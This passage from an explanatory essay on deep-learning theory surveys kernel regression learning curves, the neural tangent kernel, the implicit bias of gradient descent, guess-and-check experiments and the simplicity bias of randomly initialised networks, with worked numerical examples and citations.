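|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.08 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 1.40 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.033 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.0016 | 0.079 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.0002 | 0.015 |

With no examples, the learner outputs zero and has an error of 1, so if the target is b, one example is worse than none. Simon and colleagues show that this happens to any mode with a small enough eigenvalue, because the learner mistakes it for modes that are easier to learn. The bias is soft, so with enough data the learner recovers b too.

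The derivation of the error formula is not rigorous. It treats the eigenfunctions' values as independent Gaussian variables, which is rarely true, but the formula closely matched experiments on synthetic data and on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. One part of the theory is exact. At δ = 0, the learnabilities of all the modes add up to n for any kernel, so changing the kernel can only redistribute this fixed total. Simon and colleagues present this as a stronger version of the no-free-lunch theorem, because it averages over one set of basic functions instead of every possible target.

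### Measuring the match between kernel and data

The theory also identifies the property of the data that matters. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Spectral bias and task-model alignment explain generalization in kernel regression*, define C(ρ) as the fraction of the target that lies in the ρ modes with the largest eigenvalues:

C(ρ) = (v₁² + … + v_ρ²) / Σᵢ vᵢ².

If one of two noise-free targets on the same inputs has a higher C(ρ) at every ρ, its error, as a fraction of its error with no data, is lower at every sample size. Canatar and colleagues call this property *task-model alignment*.

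The error formula accurately predicted the learning curves for two MNIST tasks, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s. The kernel needed fewer examples for 0s and 1s. The eigenvalues were very similar for both pairs, so they alone could not explain this difference. But C(ρ) rose faster for 0s and 1s, meaning that more of the target lay in the leading modes.

A target can be easy to describe and still align very badly with a kernel. The parity function takes d numbers, each +1 or −1, and its output depends only on whether the number of +1s is odd or even. Simon and colleagues consider kernels whose value does not change when both inputs are rotated in the same way. They prove that for odd d, the error on parity is at least (1 − n/2ᵈ⁻¹)² for n up to 2ᵈ⁻¹. When d = 31, an error of 0.25 requires at least a quarter of all possible inputs, or about 537 million examples. The proof uses the fact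 that total learnability is fixed and that parity has the smallest eigenvalue among 2ᵈ⁻¹ modes, so its learnability is at most n/2ᵈ⁻¹.

### When a neural network becomes a kernel method

Gradient descent on a neural network also involves a kernel. Suppose the loss is half the sum of squared errors on the training data. One small step changes each weight wᵢ by −η Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ) ∂f(xⱼ)/∂wᵢ. To first order, the network's output at any input x therefore changes by

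−η Σⱼ K(x, xⱼ)(f(xⱼ) − yⱼ), with K(x, x′) = Σᵢ (∂f(x)/∂wᵢ)(∂f(x′)/∂wᵢ).

This K is the *neural tangent kernel*, which Jacot and colleagues introduced in 2018. Two inputs are similar under it if the weight changes that raise the output at one also raise the output at the other. In general, the kernel changes as the weights change. But if the layers become infinitely wide while the random starting weights shrink in proportion to 1/√width, each weight moves so little during training that the kernel stays fixed. Together, the weights' movements still produce a large change in the output.

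In this limit, a network that starts with zero output and trains until it fits the data computes the same function as kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel and δ = 0. The kernel depends on the network's layers and nonlinear function, so we can work out the bias from the design. The match is also good for networks of ordinary size on some problems. Bordelon and colleagues found that their formula fitted networks with four layers and 500 units per hidden layer on synthetic data, and Simon and colleagues found good agreement on one task with only 20 units per layer.

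### Low frequencies before high ones

*Spectral bias* is the tendency of neural networks to learn slowly varying components of a target before rapidly varying ones. By 2019, Rahaman et al. and Xu et al. had reported experiments in which networks fitted the low frequencies first, and the neural tangent kernel explains why this happens.

With very small steps, the network's outputs on the training inputs follow du/dt = −K(u − y), where u lists those outputs, y lists the correct ones, and K is now the table of similarities between training inputs. The error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue μ shrinks as e^(−μt), so if the eigenvalue is 100 times smaller, the error takes 100 times as long to shrink by the same factor. When the number of examples n is large, μ is roughly nλ, where λ is the eigenvalue of the corresponding mode. The network therefore fits the modes with the largest eigenvalues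 first, and these modes also need the fewest examples.

Relating eigenvalues to frequencies requires knowing how the inputs are distributed. Bordelon and colleagues assume they are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. The eigenfunctions of a fully connected network's kernel are then spherical harmonics, which are the sphere's version of sine waves on a circle, and each has a frequency k. When d is large, there are about dᵏ/k! harmonics at frequency k. These all have the same eigenvalue, which is roughly inversely proportional to their number, so higher frequencies have smaller eigenvalues.

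The total learnability is at most n, so learning every mode at frequency k takes at least as many examples as there are modes at that frequency. In 100 dimensions, that is about 100 examples for k = 1, 5,000 for k = 2, 167,000 for k = 3 and 4.2 million for k = 4. Bordelon and colleagues saw trained networks learn in these stages. In one experiment, a four-layer network began to learn a target of frequency 2 only after about 200 examples, and made no progress on a target of frequency 4 over the range tested.

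### Predicting learning curves on real images

Photographs are not spread evenly over a sphere. Researchers working with real data had previously built the table of similarities between images and computed its eigenvectors numerically, which gives accurate predictions but does not show what the modes are. In *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025) propose an explicit formula for the modes.

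Their starting point is the covariance of the images, which records how strongly each pair of pixel values varies together. From it one can find the principal directions, the independent patterns along which the images vary, and the variance γᵢ along each. Let zᵢ be an image's position along direction i, rescaled to variance 1. The proposed eigenfunctions are products of Hermite polynomials in these positions, such as z₁, z₁z₂ and (z₁² − 1)/√2. The eigenvalue of a product with degree αᵢ in direction i is

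λ = c_ℓ · γ₁^α₁ · γ₂^α₂ · …,

where ℓ is the total degree and c_ℓ depends on the kernel.

Suppose γ₁ = 0.2 and γ₂ = 0.02, and the kernel is Gaussian with σ = 1, so that the c_ℓ are all equal. Leaving out that common factor, the eigenvalues are 0.2 for z₁, 0.04 for the quadratic in z₁, 0.02 for z₂ and 0.004 for z₁z₂. The learner therefore learns a quadratic function of z₁, the high-variance direction, before a linear function of z₂, the low-variance direction. Kernel regression on images assumes that the label is mostly a low-degree polynomial in the directions along which images vary most.

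Karkada and colleagues proved the formula only for Gaussian inputs and in limiting cases, such as a very wide Gaussian kernel. They also tested it on three image datasets: ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, photographs of house numbers (SVHN), and CIFAR-5m, which contains over five million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10. The tasks included telling vehicles from animals and odd digits from even ones. The predicted learning curves closely matched the measured ones. For polynomial targets on ImageNet, the theory also predicted how many examples the learner needed to reach an error of 0.5, including the constant factors that most theories leave out.

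The formula works less well when the data are far from Gaussian, as with MNIST and a table of mushroom characteristics. It does better on more complex images, since these vary in many directions and look more Gaussian. In some tests, Karkada and colleagues also rescaled the images, which brought them closer to the conditions the formula requires.

The prediction also needs labels. The covariance comes from the images alone, but the researchers measured the target's coefficients from labelled images, typically using 80,000 images for 30,000 polynomials. They acknowledge that finding all the coefficients would be as hard as the original learning problem. So the method cannot forecast performance on a task without labelled data. It is mainly useful as an explanation, because one set of measured coefficients predicts the learning curves of many kernels.

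### Where networks depart from kernels

The hidden layers of a network turn each input into a list of numbers, its internal representation. In the limit where the tangent kernel stays fixed, these numbers hardly change during training, so the network only learns how to combine the features that its random starting weights gave it. In practice, most networks also do *feature learning*, meaning that their internal representations change to suit the task. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) calls networks with nearly fixed features "lazy" and those that learn features "rich".

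Even an infinitely wide network learns features, rather than staying lazy, if its final layer's weights shrink in proportion to 1/width instead of 1/√width. The hidden weights then have to move further to produce the same output. The scale of the output has a similar effect in small networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 30, the loss fell while the hidden weights barely moved. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the hidden weights grew and clustered around the target network's three directions.

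Feature learning can greatly reduce the number of examples a network needs. Theorists have proved this for some targets that depend on only a few directions in the input, and Simon, Kunin and colleagues note that fixed-feature theories often overestimate how much data real networks require. This benefit varies with the task. On a subset of MNIST, Bordelon and colleagues found that a network and its tangent kernel had matching learning curves. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor* points out that infinite-width kernels reach small errors on CIFAR-10 and reproduce many other properties of ordinary networks. There is also evidence that language models stay close to the fixed-feature regime during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a trained model to a task.

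The order in which a kernel learns functions also seems to hold roughly for networks that learn features. Karkada and colleagues trained three-layer, feature-learning networks on single Hermite polynomials of CIFAR-5m images and timed how long each took to reach an error of 0.1. The networks learned the polynomials in the order their formula predicts for kernels, but the times grew roughly as 1/√λ, rather than the 1/λ that the exponential formula above gives for a fixed kernel. A polynomial with a hundredth of the eigenvalue thus took about 10 times as long instead of 100. This suggests that the kernel's ranking is informative about rich networks, although they learn the leading modes faster than the others by a smaller factor than the kernel predicts. The targets were single polynomials, however, so the result may not extend to the labels of photographs.

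For kernel regression, we can state the preference before training as an ordered list of eigenfunctions, measure how much of the target lies in the leading ones, and calculate the test error from that. Nobody can yet do this in general for networks that learn features. Their tangent kernel changes during training in response to the labels, so a list of eigenfunctions computed beforehand does not describe what they will learn. The kernel computed after training describes the finished network better, but it is a result of the bias that needs explaining. Without a stated preference, it is also unclear which property of photographs or sentences to measure.

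In the solved case, we can use the theory to measure how well a kernel's leading modes match the labels of natural images and to predict the consequences of that match. But the theory does not explain why the labels people care about depend so much on the directions in which images vary most.

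## Does the bias come from gradient descent or from the network?

The *implicit bias of training* is any preference among equally good fits that comes from the optimisation method and its starting point. Mathematicians have worked out this preference for several simple models. On a rival view, gradient descent matters much less. If most of the weight settings that fit the data generalise well, almost any method of finding one will work.

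### One training example, several answers

Suppose a linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the only training example is the input (1, 2) with output 5. Every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits this example. Gradient descent on the squared error changes the weights in proportion to the input, so if it starts from (0, 0), it can only move along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2). It stops at w = (1, 2), the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights.

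We can also write each weight as a square, wᵢ = uᵢ², and let gradient descent adjust u₁ and u₂, both starting from a small value α. The slope of the loss with respect to uᵢ contains the factor uᵢxᵢ, so both grow exponentially, u₂ at twice the rate of u₁. With very small steps, u₁ = αeˢ and u₂ = αe²ˢ, where s increases until the model fits. This gives w₁ = α√w₂. As α shrinks, the weights tend to (0, 2.5), the fit whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values.

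For the new input (1, 0), the plain model predicts 1 and the squared model predicts almost 0. The squared model behaves as if only a few of the inputs matter.

The starting size makes a difference too. If wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² and all four numbers start at α, the model's first output is zero whatever α is. Training then ends at these weights:

| Starting value α | w₁ (also the prediction at (1, 0)) | w₂ |
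|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 1 | 0.925 | 2.038 |
| 0.1 | 0.155 | 2.422 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 2.492 |

Changing the optimiser gives yet another answer. At the start of training, Adam, a very common optimiser, uses roughly only the sign of each slope. If every step used only the sign, w₁ and w₂ in the plain model would grow equally and reach (1.67, 1.67), for a prediction of 1.67. So even with two weights, the bias depends on the optimiser, the starting point and the way the weights enter the model.

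### What theorists have proved

Soudry and colleagues (2018) worked out where gradient descent leads in logistic regression, a linear classifier with labels y = ±1 and loss log(1 + e^(−y w·x)) on each example. They assumed that some w classifies every training example correctly. The loss then never reaches zero and the weights grow forever, but their direction converges to the one with the *maximum margin*, which keeps the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. This happens because each example contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−y w·x). If y w·x is 10 for one example and 20 for another, the second contributes about 1/22,000 as much, so the examples nearest the boundary eventually determine the direction. Convergence is very slow, with an error that shrinks like 1/log t after t steps.

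*Matrix factorisation* is the standard test case with more than one layer. The learner estimates an unknown matrix from some measurements, such as a few of its entries, and represents the estimate as a product of matrices W_N⋯W₁. This product is a deep linear network, which has no nonlinear function between layers. Any matrix is a sum of simple components, each with a strength called its *singular value*, and the *rank* is the number of nonzero singular values. For example, a table of film ratings has low rank if a few patterns of taste account for it.

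Menon and Yu (2025), in *An Entropy Formula for the Deep Linear Network*, review an equation that shows how each singular value σ changes under gradient descent with tiny steps:

dσ/dt = −N σ^(2−2/N) ∂L/∂σ.

The equation requires the weights to start balanced, meaning W_{p+1}ᵀW_{p+1} = W_pW_pᵀ for neighbouring layers. With one layer, the factor in front of the slope is 1. With two layers it is 2σ, so a singular value of 0.01 moves 100 times more slowly than a singular value of 1 under the same slope. With three layers, it moves about 460 times more slowly. A network that starts with small weights therefore learns components one at a time, and if a few of them are enough to fit the data, the result has low rank. According to Simon and colleagues, smaller starting weights, more layers, noisier updates from small batches, and a penalty on large weights all strengthen this greedy order.

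The theory has gaps even here. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent from a small start minimises the sum of the singular values. Later work refuted this, and nobody has found an explicit measure to replace it. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) could rely on only one theorem that guarantees a low error for gradient descent with finite steps and an ordinary random start. It covers two-layer linear networks, if the measurements roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix.

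For nonlinear classifiers, the main result concerns *homogeneous* networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. ReLU networks qualify if they have no connections that skip layers and no bias terms (added constants) after the first layer. Lyu and Li, and separately Ji and Telgarsky, showed in 2020 that once the logistic loss is low enough, the direction of the weights tends to that of a candidate solution to the problem of finding the smallest weights that classify every training example with margin at least 1. The candidate satisfies the standard necessary conditions for a solution, but it may not even be a local optimum. It is also hard to say in general which functions a network can compute with small weights.

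### Gradient descent with a curvature penalty

Most of these theorems assume infinitely small steps. Real steps have a finite size η, which adds another preference. The *sharpness* S of the loss at some weight setting is its largest curvature in any direction. In a bowl of curvature S, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηS, so the weights move further away with every step if S is above 2/η. With η = 0.01, the limit is 200. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that when each step uses all the training data, sharpness typically rises to this limit and then stays near it, while the loss keeps falling unevenly.

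In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2025), Cohen and colleagues derived an equation for this behaviour. Near the limit, the weights bounce back and forth along the sharpest direction u. If w is the smoothed path and x is the current displacement along u, the gradient is approximately

∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w).

The displacement x averages to zero over the bounces, so the middle term drops out. But x² is never negative, so the last term stays. The smoothed path then follows

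dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)],

where σ² is now the average of x² and time counts steps. In other words, gradient descent acts as if it were lowering the loss plus a penalty on sharpness. Nobody chooses the strength of the penalty. It is zero while the sharpness is below 2/η, and afterwards it takes whatever value holds the sharpness at that limit. The derivation isn't rigorous, but the predicted paths closely matched real training on a variety of networks. Cohen and colleagues derived similar equations for RMSProp, a relative of Adam.

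This is the most realistic of the accounts, since it applies to ordinary network designs. However, it describes the path the weights take during training without identifying the functions the network ends up learning. Low sharpness also doesn't guarantee generalisation. When two-layer ReLU networks without bias terms learn the parity of two inputs, every flattest fit generalises, but with bias terms, at least one flattest fit is wrong on every unseen input.

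None of these results determines the bias of a network in current use. Language models have connections that skip layers, which homogeneous networks cannot have, and engineers train them with Adam on small batches. Training also usually stops long before the model fits its training text exactly, so a theorem about which exact fit it eventually reaches does not apply. The bias may not even have the form theorists have looked for. For a single ReLU unit trained on squared error, theorists have proved that there is no informative measure of the weights that gradient descent always minimises. Simon and colleagues conclude that each solvable nonlinear model captures part of the behaviour, and that no unified framework has emerged.

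### Does most of the weight space generalise?

According to the *volume hypothesis*, gradient descent is not essential for generalisation. A procedure called *guess and check* repeatedly draws all the weights at random and keeps the first setting that fits the training data. Only the distribution of the draws makes some fits more likely than others, so the procedure will usually generalise only if settings that generalise well fill most of the space of fits.

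The squared model shows how a network can have a bias without an optimiser. If we draw u₁ and u₂ uniformly at random between −3 and 3 until u₁² + 2u₂² is close to 5, the weight w₁ can be anywhere from 0 to 5, but it is within 0.5 of one end 41% of the time. Drawing w₁ and w₂ uniformly instead lowers this to 20%, so squaring alone favours solutions with one weight near zero. This guess-and-check method lands near (5, 0) as often as near (0, 2.5), whereas gradient descent from small starting values always goes to (0, 2.5).

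Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested the hypothesis on real networks. They showed that bad fits exist by altering the loss to reward test errors, which made small networks fit 11 training examples while failing on five test examples. Their main experiment used LeNet, a small convolutional network with just over 10,000 weights, on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained it on 2 to 32 images and tested it on 10,000. The network is flexible enough on this task to classify every training image correctly and every test image wrongly.

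Guess and check, with each weight drawn between −1 and 1, still did about as well on the test images as stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the ordinary version of gradient descent that uses a few examples per step. On MNIST, guess and check did much better than a linear model. Wider networks did better, and so did settings of the weights with a lower training loss, even among those that already classified every training image correctly.

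Chiang and colleagues compared guess and check with SGD only at similar levels of training loss. Without this restriction SGD would look much better, because most of the random fits have a higher loss. The experiment is therefore good evidence that SGD has little advantage *at a given loss*, but it leaves out the advantage SGD gets from reaching a lower loss than a typical random fit.

The small samples are also hard to avoid. If a random network had an even chance of getting each label right, independently of the others, it would fit 32 labels about once in 4 billion draws, and 1,000 labels essentially never. Real networks are less erratic, but the difficulty still grows very fast with the number of labels. For larger samples, Chiang and colleagues used methods that improve an existing set of weights by trial and error, such as changing one weight at a time. These too generalised about as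 well as SGD. They acknowledge that this doesn't directly support the volume hypothesis, since a step-by-step search may have an implicit bias of its own. An earlier paper, *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, has a similar limitation. It compared 11 gradient methods and two others on a larger image network. All generalised far better than a linear model, but the results differed between optimisers.

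### Narrow teachers

Buzaglo and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-Uniform Bias*, proved a version of the hypothesis for networks in which each weight takes one of Q values. They assumed that a narrower network, the *teacher*, labels every input correctly. A simplified proof goes as follows. Let p be the probability that random weights make the large network compute exactly the teacher's function. Such weights fit any training set. A function with an error rate above ε fits n independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). So the chance that guess and check returns a function with error above ε is at most e^(−εn)/p. This is no more than δ once

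n ≥ (log 1/p + log 1/δ) / ε.

The probability p is larger than one might expect, because a network can imitate the teacher with most of its weights left free. A network with D layers of width W imitates a teacher of width w and the same depth if w units in each layer copy the teacher's units and ignore the other units. This fixes only the weights leading into those w units, about wWD in total, so log 1/p is at most about wWD log Q. With w = 10, W = 1,000 and D = 10, 100,000 of the 10 million weights are fixed. If Q = 16 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 2.8 million examples, compared with 277 million if all the weights had to be fixed.

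The argument is closely related to the Occam bound, with p as the weight given to the teacher's function. The weighting in that bound can be unrelated to the learner, but here it is the learner's actual bias, because guess and check returns functions in proportion to the share of weight settings that compute them.

In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) extended the theorem to ReLU networks with continuous weights. An exact copy of the teacher then has probability zero, so they let each copied weight vary slightly and used strongly negative bias terms to switch off the extra units. They showed that many such near-copies fit the data if small changes to the teacher's weights change its output only slightly. For a teacher with d layers, the error of a random fit is at most of order wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors.

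Their theorem also allows for wrong labels, which the network has to fit along with the correct ones. If a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the theorem's upper bound on the error is roughly that share multiplied by the width W, or more. For a network 1,000 units wide, the bound is uninformative unless fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong.

These theorems come closer than most to stating an assumption about the world, namely that a narrow network can compute the target, at least approximately. They do not show that this holds for photographs or sentences. Madhow and Wang also derive a guarantee for targets that are merely smooth, using known results on how well small networks approximate them. For a target on p inputs with β degrees of smoothness, the average error falls at least as fast as n^(−β/(β+2p)). With β = 1 and p = 100, the exponent is 1/201, so halving the guaranteed error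 would take 2²⁰¹ times as many examples. For this approach to explain success on images, a narrow network must be able to approximate the target for some reason other than smoothness.

### Width and depth

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, disputed the experimental evidence. Alexander and colleagues report that Peleg and Hein found confounding factors in Chiang and colleagues' method and got different results when they varied the width and depth of the networks. Guess and check generalised worse than gradient descent, and wider networks generalised better only with gradient descent. Greater depth made both methods generalise worse, but Peleg and Hein were cautious about that finding because it conflicts with much other evidence that depth helps.

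To remove such confounding factors, Alexander and colleagues studied matrix factorisation, where they could prove results about guess and check. They scored each fit on measurements unrelated to those in the training data. For activations with σ(−z) = −σ(z), such as tanh or no activation, they proved that guess and check gets worse as the width k grows, until it does no better than a single random setting drawn without looking at the data. With normally distributed weights, any remaining advantage shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. Together with the theorem for two-layer linear networks, they believe this is the first proof of a case where gradient descent generalises and guess and check does not.

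This is because the entries of a very wide random product behave like independent bell-curve variables, so knowing some combinations of them gives no information about unrelated combinations. Likewise, in the plain two-weight model, if w₁ and w₂ come from independent bell curves with variance 1, the training example fixes w₁ + 2w₂ but leaves 2w₁ − w₂ as random as before.

Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices tends to have one dominant component, because each multiplication stretches some directions more than others and the differences build up. Alexander and colleagues proved that for linear networks with a rank-one target matrix, the probability that a random fit generalises badly falls in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of layers. They rescaled the weights so that their product had size 1, and used the same condition on the measurements as before.

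They also ran experiments on 5 × 5 matrices of rank one, with 15 measurements. Such a matrix has 25 entries but only 9 degrees of freedom, so a learner that assumes low rank has enough data. Guess and check got worse with width and better with depth. Gradient descent did well throughout, although somewhat less well with Leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU. Ordinary ReLU was impractical because it set so many entries to zero that guess and check needed too many draws.

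The result for width is consistent with the narrow-teacher theorems. Their bounds grow in proportion to W, so they eventually guarantee nothing if the width keeps increasing while the number of examples stays the same. Alexander and colleagues also hold the required training loss fixed as the width grows, and they do not rule out that requiring a low enough loss would make guess and check work at any given width.

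There is also reason to doubt that the failure carries over to photographs. In matrix factorisation, each column of the matrix is the network's output for a different basis vector, such as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). These inputs are at right angles to each other, and with the activations in the theorem, the similarity measure of a very wide random network treats them as completely unrelated. The corresponding measure for image networks treats two photographs of cats as related, so fitting one gives information about the other. Wide random networks may therefore generalise on images. Peleg and Hein's experiments suggest only that they gain less from extra width than trained networks do.

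On present evidence, both the network and the optimiser contribute. Guess and check works too well on small image tasks for gradient descent to be the only source of the bias. But the choice of optimiser and starting weights can change the solution, and nobody has sampled random weights that fit the training data for a network and training set of realistic size.

Even if most fits generalise, what counts as "most" depends on how the weights are drawn. Squaring the weights in the two-weight model doubled the share of nearly sparse solutions, although the model could still compute every function with non-negative weights. For deep linear networks, Menon and Yu calculated the exact volume of the balanced weight settings that produce each matrix. For a two-layer network and a 2 × 2 matrix with singular values σ₁ and σ₂, this volume is proportional to √(σ₁ + σ₂). For ReLU networks, Madhow and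 Wang have only a lower bound on the volume of the settings that reproduce a given teacher network. A large volume is not always a good sign. In a toy example of Chiang and colleagues, one boundary between two classes occupied over 10,000 times the volume of another, and they ask whether such a bias could explain why tiny changes to an image can make a classifier mislabel it.

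## Do neural networks prefer simple functions, and simple in what sense?

A *simplicity bias* is a tendency to choose functions that are simple by some stated measure. Small networks show a strong simplicity bias even before training. But "simple" can mean smooth, easy to compress or easy to compute, and a function that is very simple by one of these measures can be very complex by another.

### Drawing weights at random

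The *parameter-function map* takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Many settings can give the same function, so if we draw the weights at random, some functions come up more often than others.

Suppose a single unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. The weights w₁ and w₂ are drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. Both are negative a quarter of the time, and the unit then always outputs 0. Both are positive a quarter of the time, and the unit then computes "x₁ or x₂". In the remaining half of cases, it computes x₁, x₂, "x₁ but not x₂" or "x₂ but not x₁", each with an overall probability of 1/8. It never computes "x₁ and x₂".

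In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) drew up to 10 billion sets of weights for a small network and counted how often each function came up. The network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. Seven inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations, so each function is a string of 128 bits, and the network can compute almost all of the 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions.

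The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, with the r-th most common function having a probability of about 1/(88.7r). The most common function came up about 1.1% of the time, and the hundredth about 0.011%. If all functions were equally likely, 10 billion draws would almost certainly never give the same one twice. Drawing the weights from a different distribution had very little effect on the relationship between rank and probability.

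Valle Pérez and colleagues measured complexity with a Lempel–Ziv method, one of a family used in many file-compression programs. It reads the string from left to right and cuts it into phrases, each the shortest one that has not appeared before, so a repetitive string has only a few long phrases. The number of phrases is a rough substitute for *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs the string, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. All the common functions had low Lempel–Ziv complexity.

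A result from information theory had led them to expect this. If K(f) is the complexity of a function f, its probability satisfies

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound holds because common functions have short descriptions. Anyone who knows the network's design can, in principle, list all functions from most to least probable. At most 1/P(f) functions are as probable as f, so it takes about log₂(1/P(f)) bits to give f's position in the list. K(f) can exceed this only by the length of the instructions for making the list, and rearranging gives the bound with a = 1.

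The bound implies that a function with no short description must be rare, but a function with a short description can be rare too. The bound also doesn't prove that a network is biased, because a network that computed all functions equally often would satisfy it. The evidence for a bias comes from the sampling. Valle Pérez and colleagues also sampled a four-layer convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They again found that common functions were simpler, this time measuring complexity by the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely the boundaries between classes are packed.

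### Weakening the bias

They argued that this bias is the main reason why neural networks generalise. But they couldn't change the bias much in a ReLU network, so some other property could have been responsible. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, varied it by using networks with ten layers of 40 units and the tanh activation, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. With large weights, a small change in the input can flip a unit from one end of the curve to the other. These changes build up over the layers until similar inputs have nearly unrelated outputs. The researchers drew the starting weights from a bell curve and increased its width σ from 1 to 8. At σ = 1, the distribution of functions was close to that of a ReLU network, and at σ = 8 the simplicity bias was weaker.

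They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs, stopping at the first exact fit, and tested them on the other 64. They used 1,000 random starts for each target. On simple targets, the σ = 8 networks made far more errors than the σ = 1 networks. On very complex targets, both did badly. When both fit the same 64 examples, the σ = 1 network typically learned a function simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 network learned one more complex than the target. A learner that picked uniformly at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit did no better than chance.

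The poor results at σ = 8 are surprising, because that network still favours simple functions strongly. By the researchers' estimate, it computes the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as an average function. This is not enough, because the number of functions grows roughly as 2ᴷ with their complexity K. If each function has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), then all the functions of complexity K together have a probability proportional to

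2ᴷ × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

With α = 1, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is equally likely. With α = 0.9, a network is 32 times as likely to compute some function of complexity 100 as some function of complexity 50. With α = 0.5, it is 34 million times as likely. So a network can be more likely to compute any particular simple function than any particular complex one, and still nearly always compute a complex one.

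The σ = 1 network's measured distribution over complexity was nearly flat, as α = 1 implies. Zipf's law describes a similar balance, since the functions ranked 1,000 to 2,000 have the same total probability as those ranked 1 million to 2 million. Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, argues that a distribution of this form is necessary for efficient learning.

Mingard and colleagues could also predict the complexity of the functions that training would find without modelling the optimiser. For the five most accurate functions at each level of complexity, they averaged (1 − ε)ᵐ, the chance that a function with error rate ε fits m random examples. They then multiplied this average by the probability that random weights give that complexity. The result closely matched the complexities of the functions that gradient descent found. Changing σ also affects how gradient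 descent proceeds, but this is unlikely to be the main explanation for the results, because a calculation that leaves out gradient descent predicts them so well.

In a further test, they discarded every solution more complex than a chosen limit. Raising the limit further above the target's complexity made the unbiased learner steadily worse but had little effect on the σ = 1 network, which could compute complex functions but rarely found them.

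The evidence from images is less direct. As σ or the number of layers rose, fully connected tanh networks trained on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images also generalised worse, and random networks had higher critical sample ratios. But researchers cannot count the possible functions of so many images by complexity, so the cancellation of 2ᴷ has been shown only for functions of seven inputs. The final version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, states that this account addresses why large networks generalise at all, not why one good network does better than another.

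### Which components create the bias

The behaviour of tanh suggests that not all neural networks are biased towards simple functions. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Neural Redshift* by giving networks random weights and evaluating them on a grid of inputs. With two inputs, the outputs form a greyscale picture. The team measured the picture's complexity by its proportion of high-frequency waves, its proportion of high-order polynomials, and how well it compressed.

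With ReLU, nearly every random network computed a simple function, whatever its depth or weight size. One reason is that in a ReLU network without added constants, scaling up the weights only rescales the output. With tanh, Gaussian or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size.

| Component | Effect on the complexity of random networks |
|---|---|
| ReLU and similar activations | Lower |
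| Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output | Lower, for all activations tested and at any depth |
| Layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to mean 0 and variance 1 | Lower; removes the effect of weight size |
| More units per layer | None |
| More layers | Higher, except with ReLU |
| Multiplying internal values together, as attention layers do | Higher |

Teney and colleagues also built a network with no preference among frequencies. Its random functions looked like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but it was practically useless, as one would expect from the no-free-lunch theorem. They also found that random transformers, the networks behind language models, produce sequences of low complexity, and that design changes alter this in similar ways.

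Engineers usually explain ReLU, residual connections and layer normalisation by their effect on the numerical stability of training. On this evidence, these components also help determine which functions the network favours. Engineers may therefore have ended up with a simplicity bias because they kept the components that worked.

If a network's components create its simplicity bias, different components can remove it. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let an algorithm design the activation function for each task. They represented the activation as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network from fresh random weights with the activation fixed, and an outer loop adjusted the points to reduce the error on held-out data. They measured the trained networks' complexity by total variation, which is how much the output rises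 and falls along straight paths between training inputs.

On four standard image classification tasks, the new activations were hardly better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it arrived at a curve very similar to GeLU, a smooth version of ReLU that is already widely used. But when the researchers kept the same images and had the network output the class as a number (for instance, 7 for a handwritten seven) instead of choosing among ten options, the new activations were clearly better, and more complex trained networks were more accurate. So whether a simplicity bias helps can depend on how the programmer encodes the answer.

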